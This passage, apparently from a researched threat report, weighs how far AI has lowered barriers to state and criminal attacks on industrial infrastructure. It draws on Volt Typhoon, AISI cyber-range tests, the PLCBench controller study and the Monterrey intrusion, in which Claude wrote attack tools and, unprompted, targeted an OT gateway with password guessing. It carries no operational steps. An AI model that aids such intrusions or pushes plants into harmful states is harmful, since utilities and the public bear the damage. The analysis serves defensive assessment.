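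Dragos went further in its annual report, describing several groups' study of industrial processes as removing "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences (quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*). The earlier attacks are evidence against this, since coding errors and manual recovery limited the harm even after the attackers had studied their targets. Dragos's observations deserve more weight than its forecast, because it has worked inside the victims' networks but sells protection against this threat.

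### Why has nothing been switched off?

Spying alone is a poor explanation for Volt Typhoon's ten months at Littleton, a utility with few secrets worth a state's attention for that long, other than how to turn off its power. Spying would explain the lack of disruption, though, and may still be the campaign's only purpose. Bamber and Shelley call it an espionage campaign, but they also report the assessment that it is pre-positioning. China denies any involvement.

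The argument against espionage in CISA's Volt Typhoon advisory has a weakness. CISA takes the group's habit of stealing passwords and little else as a sign that it wants lasting access, but also takes its theft of OT documents as a sign that it plans physical effects. If both theft and the absence of theft count as evidence of sabotage, no pattern of theft could count against it. The two observations are consistent if the group stole little overall and chose files about equipment when it did steal. Mapping a grid is espionage whatever the purpose, and the disagreement is over how the group intends to use what it learns.

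A lack of skill might explain why Volt Typhoon has not attempted a precise or lasting disruption, but not why it has attempted none at all. The group may not yet be able to do what the US government fears, since nobody has publicly linked it to an industrial tool like Industroyer, and VOLTZITE was still finding out what stops a process in 2025. But the 2015 attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine mainly with stolen passwords and the utilities' own software. Volt Typhoon also had stolen passwords, along with possible routes to water plants and a substation, so it could probably have caused a crude, short outage somewhere if it had wanted one.

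The remaining explanation is the US agencies' view that the group is waiting for a conflict, most likely over Taiwan. Its choice of victims in Guam and near military bases fits this view, as do the years it spent keeping its passwords current while doing little else with them. But the view is hard to test, because months without an attack fit it too. Dragos wrote that the teams behind such operations "are being told to prepare to act", but it inferred those orders from the teams' behaviour, and no government has published them.

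Waiting is still the most convincing of the three explanations, and it is compatible with a group that could already carry out a crude attack and is working towards a better one. Getting into some 200 organisations seems to have been easier for Volt Typhoon than learning the sites one by one, which was slower work. There is no public figure for how long it takes to learn a site. The number of compromised organisations may also be higher than 200. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told The Record in 2026 that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find."

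## Which of these obstacles has AI lowered so far?

AI has helped attackers most with getting into office networks and moving around in them, which Volt Typhoon already found fairly easy. There is less evidence about whether AI helps them attack the machinery. Researchers have often tested AI models on simulated company networks, but seldom on real industrial controllers, and hardly ever on learning how a working plant is built and run.

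### Getting in and moving around

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

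Those ranges were easier to attack because AISI started the model inside the network, nobody defended the network, and the designers had planted a weak path for the model to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no planted path, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

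Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

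Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons why a real company with the same network would still be harder to attack: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The head start is a problem in a test of gaining access. The missing security team matters more for a comparison with past attacks, because Volt Typhoon's main achievement was going unnoticed for years, and an unwatched range cannot measure that.

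The ranges also leave out the first break-in from outside. Volt Typhoon often got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, and models have improved at finding such flaws. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty ratings are rough.

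*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Some infrastructure is so exposed that attacking it takes little skill. In July 2026 a campaign targeted more than 100 exposed US water systems, and their weak protection is enough to explain it. The Unitronics campaign of 2023 also relied on poorly protected equipment, so the date of the 2026 campaign alone is not a reason to count it as an AI attack. AI could help attackers find more of these systems, but it could do little to make attacking them easier.

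Elsewhere, attackers clearly are using AI. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run automated hacking software, written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both reports can be right if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses, in which case AI has made access faster and cheaper without opening many new ways in.

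### Recognising and operating industrial equipment

In a well-documented intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, AI supplied OT expertise, although the attacker never reached the OT. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion at the utility, based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written scripts. Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program that it kept revising as parts failed. The GPT models processed the stolen data.

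The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no particular interest in industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude identified, unprompted, one server as a gateway to the utility's OT and rated it an important target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation and made a large automated attempt to guess the password, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT by any other route.

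It is unclear how much Claude added. Without it, someone with no OT background might have overlooked the server, or might have learned the same thing by searching for the product's name. Dragos says this kind of mapping takes considerably longer by hand, but it had no comparable manual intrusion to time. The case matters more because it suggests that attackers who aren't looking for OT, like the extortionists at Colonial Pipeline, could now learn within hours that the network they are in connects to the pump controls.

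An ordinary password stopped the Monterrey attacker, so the case does not show how well Claude would have handled the equipment behind it. AISI's first results on Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that includes industrial systems, were also inconclusive. Models got stuck in the range's IT sections, so their failure was weak evidence about their OT skills. In May 2026 the newer Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, getting through both the IT and OT sections in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI again gave the model initial access and included no defenders.

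Earlier evidence of AI's OT skill came from a contest that Dragos ran in 2025, in which participants solved security puzzles in a simulated industrial environment. An AI system finished in the top ten, according to Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*. But Alias Robotics was promoting its own product, and contest puzzles, unlike real plants, are designed to be solvable.

In August 2026, US government agencies warned in advisory AA26-231A of AI-generated tools aimed at Siemens controllers. They said that the expertise and time required for such attacks were falling. A laboratory study from the same month gives that view some support, at least for Siemens equipment. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, including a water tank and a heating system. In each run, an AI model had up to an hour and 100 actions to push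 a process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

The researchers gave the models the controller's network address, a description of the process and the harmful state to aim for. They withheld the communication protocol and the list of variables that controlled the equipment. In 98 of the 240 runs, the model never got as far as reading valid data from the controller. Almost all of those failures involved two of the four makes:

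| Controller | Runs that read valid data, all models (of 60) | GPT 5.5 runs that held the harmful state (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 60 | 12 |
| Schneider | 58 | 11 |
| Beckhoff | 12 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi | 12 | 6 |

All five AI models communicated with the Siemens controller on every attempt, but three never got any data from the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controllers. Each make used a different protocol and connection procedure, so we can't tell from the study which of the two caused the trouble. The Siemens controller was also an older one and may not be typical of those in the advisory. Still, a lack of OT expertise clearly limited most of these models on some equipment. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

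The study's task was also easier than the one Triton's developers faced, because Zhou and colleagues supplied public software libraries for communicating with industrial controllers. A model still had to choose and configure the right library, but that is closer to a competent technician's work than to working out an undocumented protocol.

### Turning control into harm

In 137 of the 240 PLCBench runs, the model changed a variable that the process depended on. In 115 it produced a sustained abnormal condition, and in 75 (31 per cent) it held the harmful state for the full 30 seconds. The controllers kept correcting the process, and in some tasks an automatic protection would activate. In the heating task, the model had to overheat the process without triggering the forced cooling that started a few degrees higher. In the hardest task, which had four connected tanks, it had to keep one tank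 too full while keeping another within a narrow range.

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the next best model succeeded in 15. Of the 40 runs in which GPT 5.5 changed a relevant variable, only two failed. In the other eight failures, it never read any data from the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. So it had more trouble communicating with the equipment than working out how to misuse it.

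Target knowledge may still be a bottleneck, because the researchers supplied much of it. They told the models which condition to cause, gave them live readings of the process, and checked beforehand that the condition was achievable. An attacker at a real pumping station would first have to work out whether overfilling a tank would do any harm or just send water into an overflow pipe. The processes were also simplified simulations with no operators to intervene. No people attempted the same tasks, with or without AI, so the study measures what the models can do but not how much they add to what an attacker could do without them.

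In one of its comparisons, the models' success rate after changing a relevant variable was 64 per cent when they could see more of the process's internal state and 44 per cent when they could see less. Live readings are not the same as stolen drawings, but the result suggests that files like those Volt Typhoon sought at Littleton could be more useful to an attacker who has a capable model to interpret them.

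Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used AI to rebuild an attack on a water plant in three hours instead of weeks. However, experts had built the setup the AI worked in, and rebuilding an attack is easier than deciding which one would work at an unfamiliar plant. The test is good evidence that AI can save specialists time, but much weaker evidence that an amateur could do the same, since an amateur would have to build the setup first. The industrial security company Frenos has also tested AI on attack planning, but it does not name the models, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

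Malware writers still vary enormously in how well they understand their targets. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts two programs. One secretly corrupts engineering simulations, and some of its triggers fire only in calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, so its writers must have known that field well. The other, ZionSiphon, was written to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, but a logic error prevents it from ever reaching its destructive code. Coding errors also defeated Industroyer's relay tool. AI coding help should make such errors rarer, but it would help less with mistakes about how the plant works, because the code could be correct and still do nothing harmful.

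### Faster, or newly capable?

Dragos and the US agencies describe AI's contribution differently. Dragos says current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS means industrial control systems) but make OT more visible to attackers who are already in the office network. It also says it has not seen attackers use AI to compromise infrastructure autonomously. The agencies stress that AI reduces the expertise and time attackers need.

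Dragos and the agencies disagree mostly about what counts as a capability. Dragos asks whether AI can do anything to industrial equipment that a skilled person could not, while the agencies ask how skilled the person needs to be. Dragos accepts the agencies' point in the same article, saying that attackers will need less OT knowledge as models get better at interpreting industrial protocols and software. The PLCBench results fit both positions. An engineer would find nothing new in what GPT 5.5 did to the controllers, but someone who had never used a controller could not have done it alone.

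For a utility, the agencies' question is more useful, since a familiar attack is just as harmful when a beginner carries it out. But Dragos's account helps correct the idea that models are already attacking plants on their own. The company sells OT monitoring, and its article concludes that firewalls and passwords are not enough without it, so its claim that AI greatly shortened the Monterrey intrusion calls for some caution. Its statement that it has seen no autonomous attacks on infrastructure is easier to trust, because a more alarming finding would have been better for sales. The agencies sell no product, but they want utilities to act, and they would face more criticism for missing a threat than for overstating one.

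### Has AI helped strong attackers more than weak ones?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier forecast that machine learning would help strong attackers more than weak ones. No one has directly compared the two groups, and the available evidence supports the forecast for some parts of an attack and contradicts it for others.

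The forecast looks wrong about access so far. State groups were already getting into well-protected networks, and AI mainly lets them do it faster and more often. Criminals using cheap open models have gained abilities they would otherwise have had to learn or buy. Their advantage is smaller than one might infer from the Zero Energy results, because AISI ran those tests on models with the safeguards off, which most criminals cannot get.

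AI's help with OT expertise again seems to have benefited weak attackers the most, relative to where they started. The Monterrey attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and still found the gateway. But there is no public case of an amateur using AI to cause physical damage at a plant. The teams behind Industroyer and Triton already had the expertise, so AI would mostly have saved them time.

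CSET's forecast holds up better on target knowledge. AI helps most when it has detailed information about the process and a realistic place to test, and states can get both more easily than criminals. A group like Volt Typhoon could give a model years of stolen network maps and operating procedures. A criminal who broke in last week would have much less to give it, unless the plant keeps its engineering files on the office network.

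The NCSC seems to be thinking mainly of strong attackers. In November 2026 it said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). This only weakly supports CSET, because China would have been among the best-equipped attackers even without AI.
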